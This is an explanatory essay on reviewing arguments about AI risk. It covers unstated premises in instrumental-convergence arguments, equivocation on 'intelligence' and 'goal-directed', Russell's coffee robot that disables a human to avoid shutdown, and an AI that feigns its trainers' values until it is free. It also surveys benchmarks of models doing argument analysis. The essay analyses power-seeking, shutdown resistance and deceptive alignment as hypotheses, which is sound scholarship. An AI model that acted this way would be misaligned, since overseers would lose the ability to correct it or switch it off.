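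Gallow illustrates the third bias with an agent that sees five prizes, one a day, and can take one or wait for the next. If its desires are random, it has a one in five chance of liking the first prize best, so it waits four times out of five. But this is not a bias towards survival. In another example, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible later choices, so random desires often favour it. Gallow also warns against inferring "likely" from "more likely". People who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to choose either. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that we need empirical work on what AI systems will want.

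Some people reply to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources with very few drawbacks, so it would be more willing to do so. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because he also says an agent must weigh the risk of failure, and greater ability lowers that risk whatever the agent wants. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people. Few of us devote our lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most of us would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little unless we know an agent's final goals. He argues that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute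 power.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that values are drawn at random. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and he doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of possible value systems that favour crime, but it barely changes his chance of having one. Whether this comparison holds for AI depends on how well training works, so the missing premise is again about what training produces.

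Specialists have found other unstated premises in the same argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, whereas Gallow found a bias towards preserving them in many decisions. An author who calls goal preservation an obvious consequence of intelligence is therefore relying on a disputed premise. A shift in the meaning of "goal" could also hide the gap, but detecting that shift requires a separate check.

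### From "AI has no biological drives" to "AI will not seek power"

The opposite conclusion often rests on an equally short argument: people seek power because evolution gave them drives to survive and compete, AI systems have no such history, and so AI systems will not seek power. Carlsmith discusses versions of this argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun.

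The conclusion is again that no AI system that people deploy will try to take control from humanity. The premises would be true and the conclusion false if a system had no drives of its own but sought power as a means of completing some task. So the missing premise is that only biological drives, or something like them, lead an agent to seek power. The people this argument should persuade are worried because power is useful as a means, so they have no reason to grant that premise, and the absence of biological drives doesn't give them one. Carlsmith observes that some versions of the argument don't address the instrumental argument, which doesn't rely on a comparison with human ambition.

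There is also some evidence against the missing premise. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. They did this without any evolutionary history of competing for resources. But moving ramps in a game is very different from taking power over people, and Carlsmith notes that the trainers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour.

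The most charitable repair gives a better argument. Evolution often rewarded power-seeking, whereas AI developers can train against it, so perhaps they can remove it easily. Carlsmith takes this version seriously. Training will presumably select strongly against any power-seeking that developers can observe, and he says it would be great news if power-seeking proved easy to remove. A reader who worries about AI can examine the evidence for this premise, such as how well good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. The author must argue for it, just as an author on the other side must argue that training will fail.

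### How well models do each step

Models usually find the main conclusion of a short argument. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract arguments from text. The model identifies the claims, chooses the main conclusion, works backwards to the premises for each claim and then suggests unstated premises. The researchers tested the system with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on 42 textbook arguments averaging 332 characters each. It found the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases, but it could not handle conclusions that were left implicit.

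The conclusion is harder to find in denser prose. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on ethics. They gave models either the premises or the conclusion and asked for the other. A second model compared the answers with reference versions. The twelve models' F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51, and every model scored lower on conclusions than on premises, by about 0.08 on average.

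Much of the shortfall came from the format of the answers. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the reference had one, which lowered their precision. They also split a reference claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves, and the scoring could give them no credit for either. When Kierans and colleagues told newer models how many premises to find, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.52 to 0.68. Adding a short explanation of what counts as a conclusion also helped most models. With the instructions that turned out to work best for each model, overall scores reached 0.65 to 0.68. Using the same instructions for every model raised the average only from 0.51 to 0.58.

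In a real review, nobody can tell the model how many premises an essay leaves out, so the gains from giving it that number will not carry over. A reviewer can still ask the model for only the premises without which the argument fails. The scores are also rough, because one model wrote the reference arguments, a single annotator built the final set from them, and the judging model agreed only moderately with a human rater. No people took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

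Kierans and colleagues also found that models barely needed the source text to recover a conclusion, and often did better without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores rose by 0.13 to 0.27 when the text was removed, apparently because the models already knew these standard arguments. The argument from instrumental convergence is at least as familiar to people who write about AI, so a model reviewing an essay on it might list Carlsmith's premises whether or not the author stated them. The second step of the procedure guards against this if the model has to quote the sentence containing each stated premise and the reader checks the quotes against the essay.

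Supplying a premise that the text doesn't contain is a different skill, and good scores on it have misled researchers. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which a model chose which of two unstated premises connected a reason to a claim. BERT, a leading language model at the time, got 77% right, about three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that it was relying on words such as "not", which appeared more often in the correct option. When they added a reversed version of each item so that these words no longer predicted the answer, BERT did no better than chance.

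*Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger test, the Argument Reasoning Tasks dataset. It uses texts in which annotators had marked the premises and conclusions. One or more of these parts are removed, and the model has to choose what is missing from five options. The dataset has 112,212 questions in 16 tasks, but only 772 questions involve finding a single premise that works jointly with a stated one, the task closest to repairing an argument. GPT-4o's F1 scores on that task ranged from 65 to 80 out of 100 across three collections of texts, where guessing would give about 20. When both premises were missing, its scores fell to between 32 and 58.

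Without a list of options, GPT-4o did far worse. On 95 questions across the tasks, it scored 25.8, even though human raters accepted suitable answers that differed from the original. In most of the failures, it copied or combined parts of the surrounding text. This result is more relevant to reviewing essays, because a reviewer gets no list of options either. However, the raters agreed only moderately, and today's models are much stronger. The removed premises were also ones that an author had thought worth stating, and premises that an author never noticed may be harder to find.

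Pirozelli and colleagues' system did well at writing unstated premises for the textbook arguments. Two raters scored whether each argument now had the premises it needed, and the average was 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 3. This corresponds to the fourth step but not the fifth. One of the arguments infers from the complexity of beavers' dams that God must guide the beavers. The system added the premise that God exists and can inspire animals to do things beyond their natural abilities. That premise helps to repair the argument, but an atheist would reject it, and the system does not check whether someone who doubts the conclusion would accept the premises it adds.

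The design also hides circular arguments. It merges claims that paraphrase each other, so a premise that restates the conclusion may be merged with the conclusion. When it searches for a claim's premises, it considers only claims it has not used yet, and if it later finds a circle, it merges the claims in it. Pirozelli and colleagues chose this design because a conclusion should not support its own premises. That rule is sensible for good arguments, but a reviewer looking for question-begging needs a tool that reports circles.

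For the fifth step, the closest tests ask models to question an argument. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected about 5,000 annotated questions meant to expose underlying assumptions, tested 11 models and found that the task was difficult for them. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes a related competition in which systems had to write three useful questions about each of 34 contributions to debates. An automatic scorer compared each question with reference questions, and human raters judged those without a close enough match. Human judgment matters here because a question about an assumption that nobody had noticed would probably not resemble any of the references.

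Other researchers test whether models point out a faulty premise without being asked. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) counts a model as successful if its answer identifies and explains at least one flaw in the stated premises. *RPCBench* (2026) runs a similar test on requests for recommendations. The 11 models it tested detected the flawed premise only about 52% of the time, but when they did, most could usually locate it and respond sensibly. False or inconsistent stated premises are easier to identify than missing ones, so these results probably overstate how often a model would point out, unprompted, that an essay lacks a premise. Asking the model directly for missing premises is safer.

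Whether a model questions a premise also depends on what it is asked to do. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how to convince one's parents that one needs a new smartphone. Its answer offered tactics but did not question why the phone was necessary. After they instructed it to play several critics, including one who challenges starting points, its answer included that question. This is only one example, but an author who asks a model to make an essay more persuasive could easily get tactics too, with no questions about the essay's premises.

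### What length adds

In a long essay, a premise may be far from the step that needs it. Carlsmith states his conditional version of instrumental convergence in section 4.2 and, a few pages later in section 4.3.1, discusses which objectives training will produce. A reviewer who saw only the first passage might report a premise as missing even though Carlsmith argues for it later. Conversely, a reviewer who remembers that an author discussed training may assume that the discussion supports whatever premise a later chapter needs, even if it covered only mild misalignment.

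Authors also drop qualifications partway through an argument. Carlsmith's "in general and by default" applies only to systems with problematic objectives, but an essay that cites him may begin with that condition and end with "AI will seek power". Sceptics can do the same by reporting that Gallow has refuted instrumental convergence, even though his results assume random desires and still include three biases.

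Thorstad finds a similar unsupported step in a paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their theorems imply that, under most ways of reassigning rewards among the possible outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. They suggest that agents would therefore generally stop people from switching them off, and then conjecture that agents will tend to gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that resisting shutdown would help to explain how an AI that wanted control could succeed in taking it, but does not show that an AI would want control.

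To catch these changes, the reviewer should include each qualification in the list of stated premises, in the author's own words. Whenever the author relies on a premise again, the reviewer can compare the new wording with the old. If "systems with problematic objectives" has become "AI systems", the missing premise is that AI systems will have problematic objectives.

The evidence on how length affects models is mixed. Kierans and colleagues found that giving a model the whole encyclopedia article instead of the relevant paragraph made little difference. That is only mildly reassuring, because the models' existing knowledge covered many of these arguments. Pirozelli and colleagues' system did much worse on student essays than on shorter medical abstracts. Even when the researchers supplied the correct claims and premises, its F1 score for linking them was 23 out of 100 on the essays and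 52 on the abstracts. They suggest that length is part of the reason, but the two kinds of text differ in other ways, and an earlier specialised system scored 56 on the essays without being given the correct claims and premises.

Gemechu and colleagues got the opposite result. On chains of premises and conclusions, GPT-4o scored 90 on scientific papers, which averaged 324 marked parts, and only 54 on transcripts of a television debate programme, which averaged 15. They explain that the wrong options came from random places in the same text. In a long paper, most of those options were about something else, so the model could choose the right one by topic. A test on long documents can therefore be easier than one on short ones. None of these three studies had models look for an unstated premise in a long persuasive essay.

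For an essay of that kind, it makes sense to have the model first list the premises section by section, with quotations, and then look for gaps using only that list. The list puts claims from distant pages next to each other, and the person who asked for the review can check the quotations in a few minutes. The first pass is worth running more than once, because Pirozelli and colleagues found that the structures their system produced varied considerably between runs. If two runs produce different versions of the author's conclusion, the reviewer should go back to the first step before looking for missing premises.

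## Checking whether a key term changes meaning

Listing the premises also puts every use of an important word side by side, which makes it easier to see whether the word keeps its meaning. Critics have accused well-known arguments about AI risk of changing the sense of "intelligence" or "goal-directed" partway through. A substitution test helps to decide whether such a charge is right:

1. Pick a term that connects the steps of the argument, and list every use of it.
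2. Beside each use, write the sense in which that step is true, or at least supported.
3. If the senses differ, choose one and put its definition in place of the word throughout.
4. See whether any premise has become false or lost its support, then repeat with the other sense.

A shift in a key term's meaning is harmless if one sense, used throughout the argument, makes every premise true and the conclusion still follows. If every sense makes at least one premise false, the argument equivocates.

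Suppose a writer argues that banks will use autonomous AI systems to approve loans, that an autonomous system can make thousands of mistakes before anyone notices, and that the banks' systems will therefore be able to do so. In the first premise, "autonomous" seems to mean that no person approves each decision. That sense also works in the second premise, because thousands of bad loans can go through before an audit if nobody approves them one by one. The argument therefore passes the check, even though the second premise may suggest a stronger sense, that nobody is watching at all.

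Suppose the essay says instead that an autonomous system chooses its own goals, and concludes that the banks' systems will choose theirs. If "autonomous" means working without approval for each decision, the new premise is false, because a thermostat works that way and does not choose the temperature. If it means self-governing, the argument begs the question, because the claim that banks will use autonomous systems already contains the conclusion.

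### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument for existential risk from AI to three lines:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

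The premise about goals is Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis". Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in nearly every domain of interest, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. But when he defends the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental reasoning, the ability to find the means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense, but the two premises can't be combined if "intelligence" means something different in each. So they test the argument with each sense in turn, using the same one in both premises.

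If both premises refer to general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis loses its support. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them. An agent that outperforms people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same, so Müller and Cannon say the thesis would need "very substantial new arguments". But they have not shown that it is false. Bostrom claims only that a highly intelligent agent could in principle have almost any final goal, and he could be right even though people sometimes revise their goals.

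If both premises use instrumental intelligence, the claim about control becomes the doubtful one. Müller and Cannon grant that a system could be superintelligent in this sense, but they ask how it would become dangerous. Programs such as AlphaGo already play board games better than any person and threaten nobody. In the usual story, a chess computer realises that it would win more often with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and perhaps no humans. To realise this, it must consider things outside the game. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to do that should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth it. They imagine a Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "Keeping a promise is better than not keeping it", and they find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought and exclude the second.

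Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the instrumental sense of "intelligence" can be used throughout the argument. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals. In his example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy it and every paperclip the stronger AI found, but offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return for a change of goal. In both cases the AI reflects on its goal as a means of getting paperclips, so its reasoning is still instrumental.

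Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which his critics might call a thought "accessible" to an AI. In the first, the AI only has to be able to consider whether the thought is true, so a superintelligent Go program has access to every thought about promises that people have. In the second, the AI has to be able to conclude that the thought is true. Intelligence can make a thought less accessible in this second sense, as it does with the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go program may fail to conclude that keeping promises is better because keeping them is no better by the standard of winning at Go.

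In this answer, "better" means "better for the agent's goal". Häggström considers the objection that the word might refer to something objective. He concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if three claims that philosophers dispute were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act on them.

Häggström also admits to "a bit of circularity". The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why the AI could not recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been simply to make paperclips. That answer assumes that a superintelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending. A reader who agrees with Müller and Cannon has no independent reason to accept that assumption.

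So an author can avoid equivocation by using the instrumental sense throughout, but must then argue that a system could be capable enough to escape human control and still keep a harmful final goal when it reflects. The author must also argue that the systems people actually build are likely to have such goals, because the orthogonality thesis is only that they could. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the thesis itself shifts between a weak claim about what is theoretically possible and a stronger one that makes hostile AI seem more likely.

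Even "risk" needs checking. Häggström concludes that the argument establishes a risk because nobody can be certain that all three moral claims are true, so the probability of catastrophe is above zero. His own estimate is around 10% over the next hundred years, for reasons he gives elsewhere. An essay would be using "risk" in two senses if it established only a probability above zero and then called for drastic action against a large danger.

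### Two senses of "goal-directed"

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines a longer version of the argument, in which superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, goal-directed systems will probably pursue outcomes that are terrible for people, and such systems could take control of the future. Grace suspects that the reasons for expecting goal-directed systems support one sense of "goal-directed", while the danger depends on another.

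In the strict sense, a goal-directed system is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best serves one fixed way of valuing outcomes, given its beliefs. Such a system usually has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. In a looser sense, a system is goal-directed if it reliably pushes towards some result in familiar circumstances. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, without ever looking for strange new ways to do it.

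If "goal-directed" has the looser sense throughout, companies have obvious reasons to build such systems, but the claim that the systems will want terrible outcomes loses its support. The strict sense supports the claim about danger but leaves it unclear whether companies will build such systems, because customers have a reason to avoid maximisers if they do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong. Grace compares these customers to employers, who often prefer staff who follow the rules over those who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

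Some writers argue that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, which would push it towards maximising. Grace thinks this is broadly right but doubts that every correction helps. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. To resolve the conflict, it lowers its value for oranges to match pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so it is no more consistent than before.

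Grace calls this a gap that someone may be able to fill, and defenders of the argument have tried in different ways. Some use the looser sense throughout and argue that the danger comes from the difficulty of the objective. People will want AI to do things that all of humanity cannot do now, such as preventing every disease. A system that reliably achieves such an objective must find new methods, and these defenders expect most of those methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. This version of the argument passes the substitution test for "goal-directed", but it depends on what the new methods involve. A new vaccine design, for example, need not involve manipulating anyone. The defenders point to the unintended side effects of training present-day systems. A doubter can examine that evidence without first accepting the conclusion, but it doesn't settle how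 harmful the side effects of more capable systems would be.

Others reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that pressure towards consistency will move systems from the looser sense to the strict one. This is a proper repair because it states the premise that connects the two senses, although nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Another reply is that if enough groups build advanced AI, one will eventually build a maximiser. The claim is then about at least one system rather than a typical one, so the author must also ask whether people and the other systems could contain the maximiser.

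Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, writers on both sides would do better to name the behaviour they expect, such as acquiring money without permission, than to rely on the term.

### A sceptical argument about "understanding"

An essay meant to reassure can slide in the same way:

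1. A superintelligent AI will understand human values.
2. Anyone who really understands human values will want to respect them.
3. So a superintelligent AI will want to respect human values.

If "understand" means being able to predict what people will judge right or wrong, the first line, about AI, is plausible, but the second is false, because a good con artist understands what the victim cares about and cheats them anyway. If "understand" means letting those values guide one's own conduct, the second line is nearly true by definition, but the first assumes the conclusion.

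"Learn" can cause the same problem. Grace suggests that if AI learns her values as well as it learns what faces look like, it will plausibly carry them out better than she does. Realistic generated faces are some evidence that a system could find out what she values, but to carry out her values it must also adopt them. Grace partly deals with this by discussing a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its trainers' values until it is free to act. She limits her optimism to cases where developers avoid creating such a system. Someone who repeated the comparison with faces but dropped that condition would be assuming, without saying so, that a system that learns her values also adopts them.

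### How models handle ambiguous language

No published study appears to isolate equivocation in long essays, and the puns in fallacy datasets are a poor substitute. Ambiguity tests are more useful, though most use single sentences or short questions.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces what amounts to a small substitution test. Its dataset contains 1,645 pairs of sentences, and a pair is ambiguous if different readings change how one sentence bears on the other. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but not if each is married to someone else. GPT-4 had to write out the readings and what followed from each. Human judges accepted its answers on 32% of a sample of 50 pairs, compared with about 90% for the dataset's own answers.

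Models have improved since then. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports that larger, more capable models tend to recognise more of a question's possible readings. But they may not mention those readings unless asked. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 short questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models caught 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones but also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked only for an answer, the models nearly always gave one. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also tend to settle on one reading immediately when they aren't told that a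 request is ambiguous.

A model that reviews an essay can miss a shift in meaning or report one that isn't there. If the instruction is general, it may miss a shift because each sentence is plausible alone. For example, it may read "autonomous" one way on page two and another way on page nine, and accept both sentences. Supporting text may make this worse. Su and Cardie found that models were more likely to classify a question as clear when it came with relevant passages, whether or not it was clear.

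A model told to look for ambiguity may report a shift in meaning wherever a word is vague. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the small open models it tested leaned towards "yes" when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous, and one answered yes almost every time. Vagueness alone doesn't harm an argument. "Advanced AI" has no exact boundary, but a reader can choose a reasonable one and keep to it. The argument equivocates on the term only if two premises need different boundaries and no single one would work for both.

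To guard against both errors, the user can name the key terms and require the model to quote two uses of each, say what the term means in each use, and identify which premise, if any, fails when one meaning replaces the other. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.922 out of 1 on a related task and GPT-5.1 scored 0.878. The models handled conflicting definitions well and had more trouble with ambiguous wording. But each task contained three planted ambiguities and the models had to report exactly three, whereas the number is unknown in a real review.

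### Definitions and counterexamples

The substitution test also requires a model to write definitions and judge whether a premise is false under them. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) studied a closely related skill in *The Counterexample Game*. A philosopher wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying. One copy of a model then described a case that the definition would get wrong, another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 1,200 of these rounds, and a mixture of three other models completed 6,000.

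Five raters, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, judged 60 of Opus 4.5's counterexamples and accepted 32% on average. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same counterexamples, so a model that checks its own objections this way will let many bad ones through. The raters often disagreed with one another. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, while Opus 4.5's agreement with the majority verdict was 0.42.

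The good counterexamples exposed real faults in the definitions. One definition said that a game is an activity done for fun, but a stressed professional who doesn't enjoy poker is still playing a game. All five raters accepted this objection. A bad counterexample targeted a definition of neighbours as people who live in "close proximity". The model objected that a rural family's nearest neighbour may live two miles away, and the raters replied that two miles can count as close in the countryside. The model had treated a vague phrase as a mistake, which can also lead to a false charge of equivocation.

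Opus 4.5 judged 69% of its first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from the last rounds. In the mixed group, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but Opus 4.5's ratings of their accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. Long definitions full of exceptions are also hard to substitute into an argument. Someone testing a key term should therefore stop after a round or two and judge the counterexamples personally.

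### Terms in long documents

The closest evidence on long texts comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*. They planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese technical standards and asked 14 models to find them. One category, terminology errors, covers terms in the main text that don't match the document's definitions. GPT-5.6-sol found 76% of the errors in document structure but only 23% of the terminology errors. Claude Fable 5 found 65% and 25%, and no model found more than 26% of the terminology errors.

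These figures probably understate how many errors the models detected, because an answer counted only if it gave the right section and the exact type of error. The terminology category also includes mistakes that don't involve a change of meaning. However, a technical standard defines its terms in one place, whereas a persuasive essay may never define "intelligence".

With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 51% of all the planted errors. It found 73% when Wang and colleagues had separate copies of the model search for particular kinds of error, had another copy review the whole document, and added some simple automatic checks. Without the copy that reviewed the whole document, the figure fell to about 42%. For an essay, it therefore seems worth checking each key term in a separate pass and giving the model the full text every time.

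## Checking whether a reply answers the objection

An author can state every premise, keep every term fixed and still fail to deal with the critics. Most long essays raise a few objections and answer them, and a confident answer can leave the objection untouched. A reviewer can check each answer in four steps:

1. State the objection as a claim about a particular premise or inference in the author's argument.
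2. State what the reply asserts, leaving out its tone and any remarks about the critic.
3. Suppose the reply is true, and ask whether the objection still stands.
4. If the objection falls, ask whether the critic has any reason to accept the reply that doesn't depend on the disputed claim.

The fourth step is necessary because a reply that repeats the disputed claim always passes the third step. If the claim is true, the objection to it fails.

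Suppose an essay argues that AI systems will behave well after release because developers train them to behave well. A critic objects that good behaviour in training may not carry over to situations that the training didn't cover. Here are four ways for the author to fail:

| Failure | Reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a weaker objection | "An occasional rude answer will not hurt anyone." | The critic's worry was not limited to rudeness. |
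| Changing the subject | "Delaying AI would delay cures for many diseases." | This may be a reason to release the systems, but it is no reason to expect them to behave well. |
| Restating the disputed claim | "A properly trained system behaves well in every situation." | This passes the third step, but the critic has no independent reason to believe it. |
| Conceding the point but keeping the conclusion | "That can happen, but these systems will still behave well." | The author has given up the inference and put nothing in its place. |

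A responsive reply might report tests in which trained systems behaved well in situations very unlike their training. The critic may think the tests were too few, but they bear on the disputed inference and the critic can examine them.

Conceding a point is often right. *Defend* (2026), a system that drafts authors' replies to peer reviewers, can concede, reject or mitigate a criticism. A concession is a fault only when the author neither weakens the conclusion nor finds other support for it.

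### The coffee robot

Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 opinion piece in *Scientific American*, that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, where several researchers debated it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

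The main objection came from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. He described a toy decision problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and it can press a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. Russell was objecting to the inference from "AI has no drive to dominate" to "AI will not try to take control", which needs the missing premise about biological drives discussed earlier.

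The first of LeCun's five points in reply was that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has delivered the coffee. Even if that is true, Russell's objection still stands, because his robot presses the button before it delivers the coffee. LeCun's point would answer the claim that the robot would want to survive forever.

LeCun's second point was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a super-intelligent machine with open-ended objectives and no safeguards. He later compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" LeCun accepts Russell's calculation but rejects the premise that connects it to the real world. Russell's robot presses the button only because nothing except coffee matters to it. If real designers also penalise harm to people, the toy problem doesn't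 describe the machines they will build. A reviewer would therefore be wrong to mark the reply as unresponsive, even though LeCun is discussing the competence of engineers and Russell was discussing what follows from an objective.

The reply does change LeCun's argument, though. The article's reassurance rested on the claim that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, but the reply's reassurance depends on safeguards that work. LeCun says that "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent the behaviour, but this is what Russell doubts, so the reply fails the fourth step. Later in the thread, LeCun gives some independent support. He argues that societies have long used laws to shape what people and corporations do, and that machines should be easier to control because engineers can modify their objectives directly. Someone who worries about AI can weigh that comparison without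 first agreeing that the safeguards will work.

Russell's reply to Zador has a different problem. Zador had questioned whether disabling the human is the best plan. He wrote that attacking people is risky unless the robot is all-powerful, because they may retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch instead. Russell answered that this was like denying that 2+2 is 4 because the answer would change if one of the 2s were a 3. In the problem as he had defined it, disabling the human was the best plan.

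Whether that answers Zador depends on how we read his objection. It fails if he was disputing Russell's calculation, but it stands if he was disputing whether we can learn much about real robots from it, because a result about a toy problem doesn't show that real robots will face the same choice. Zador then explained that he meant something like the second reading. He compared disabling the human to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but an odd choice. So Russell had answered a weaker objection, although Zador's wording had suggested it. When an objection can be read in two ways, a reviewer should write down both readings and test the reply against each.

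Another part of the same comment does answer the objection. Zador offered the forcefield as an example of a harmless alternative open to the robot. Russell disputes that it is harmless, because researchers also want to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. A single verdict on the whole comment would miss this answer.

Later, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks and time spent in the app. Russell replied that this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. This is good evidence against the claim that only stupid people would deploy a bad objective. But LeCun had also claimed that people can correct objectives when problems appear, and Russell's example doesn't refute that, because Facebook did correct this one. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio came closer to answering this second claim by arguing that as systems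 become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and people have less warning and less time to react.

Bengio also summarised the thread and noticed that Russell had not explicitly answered LeCun and Zador's proposal to build defensive machines to stop any AI that went wrong. Russell had only called Zador's version "terrifying" and joked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took the joke to imply an argument that defensive machines would carry weapons and could also have the wrong objectives. This argument is a better reply than Russell's own, and a model that summarises the thread might credit Russell with it. LeCun then replied that the machines would be like police whose jurisdiction covered only AI systems. Bengio's point still holds, because a machine with the wrong objective may not stay within its jurisdiction.

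### What debate-judging studies measure

Several studies test models as judges of debates, but few of them isolate whether a reply answers an objection. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, come closest because they look at which arguments attack or support which. They use a formal method called QuAD, which gives every argument a score between 0 and 1. Support raises the score and attacks lower it. For an argument with a single attacker and no supporters, the rule is:

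score = starting weight × (1 − attacker's score)

Sanayei and colleagues give every argument a starting weight of 0.5. A claim with one unanswered objection therefore scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If a reply attacks the objection, the objection's score falls to 0.25, and the claim's score rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375.

The method takes the attacks and supports from an existing map of the debate. If the map records an evasive reply as an attack on the objection, that reply would count as much in the claim's favor as a decisive one. Someone must therefore judge whether each reply answers the objection before scoring starts.

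Sanayei and colleagues gave four models from 2024 the arguments in order, without the map, and asked for a ranking by strength. The arguments came from 19 short online debates and the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. For the online debates, the average correlation with the QuAD ranking was only 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.46 when the instructions included three debates with the reasoning worked out. With the same instructions, the models did worse on the longer acts of the play. The correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.33 for the act with 39, and 0.28 for the act with 33.

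Llama 3 also did worse when the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing which ones attacked or supported which. Even with the worked examples, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. This suggests the model relied partly on the normal flow of conversation. In an essay, a reply usually comes straight after the objection, so a model that relies on position may treat the reply as an answer because of where it appears. With plain instructions, the models also ranked short arguments much better than most longer ones, but the worked examples nearly removed that difference.

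Sanayei and colleagues also had the models reconstruct the map, which is closer to the first step of checking a reply. A model got credit for a link only if it identified both arguments and whether one attacked or supported the other. On the online debates, the average F1 score was 0.31 without examples and 0.71 with three. Current models would probably do better, but a reviewer can still benefit from showing the model a worked example of one objection and its reply.

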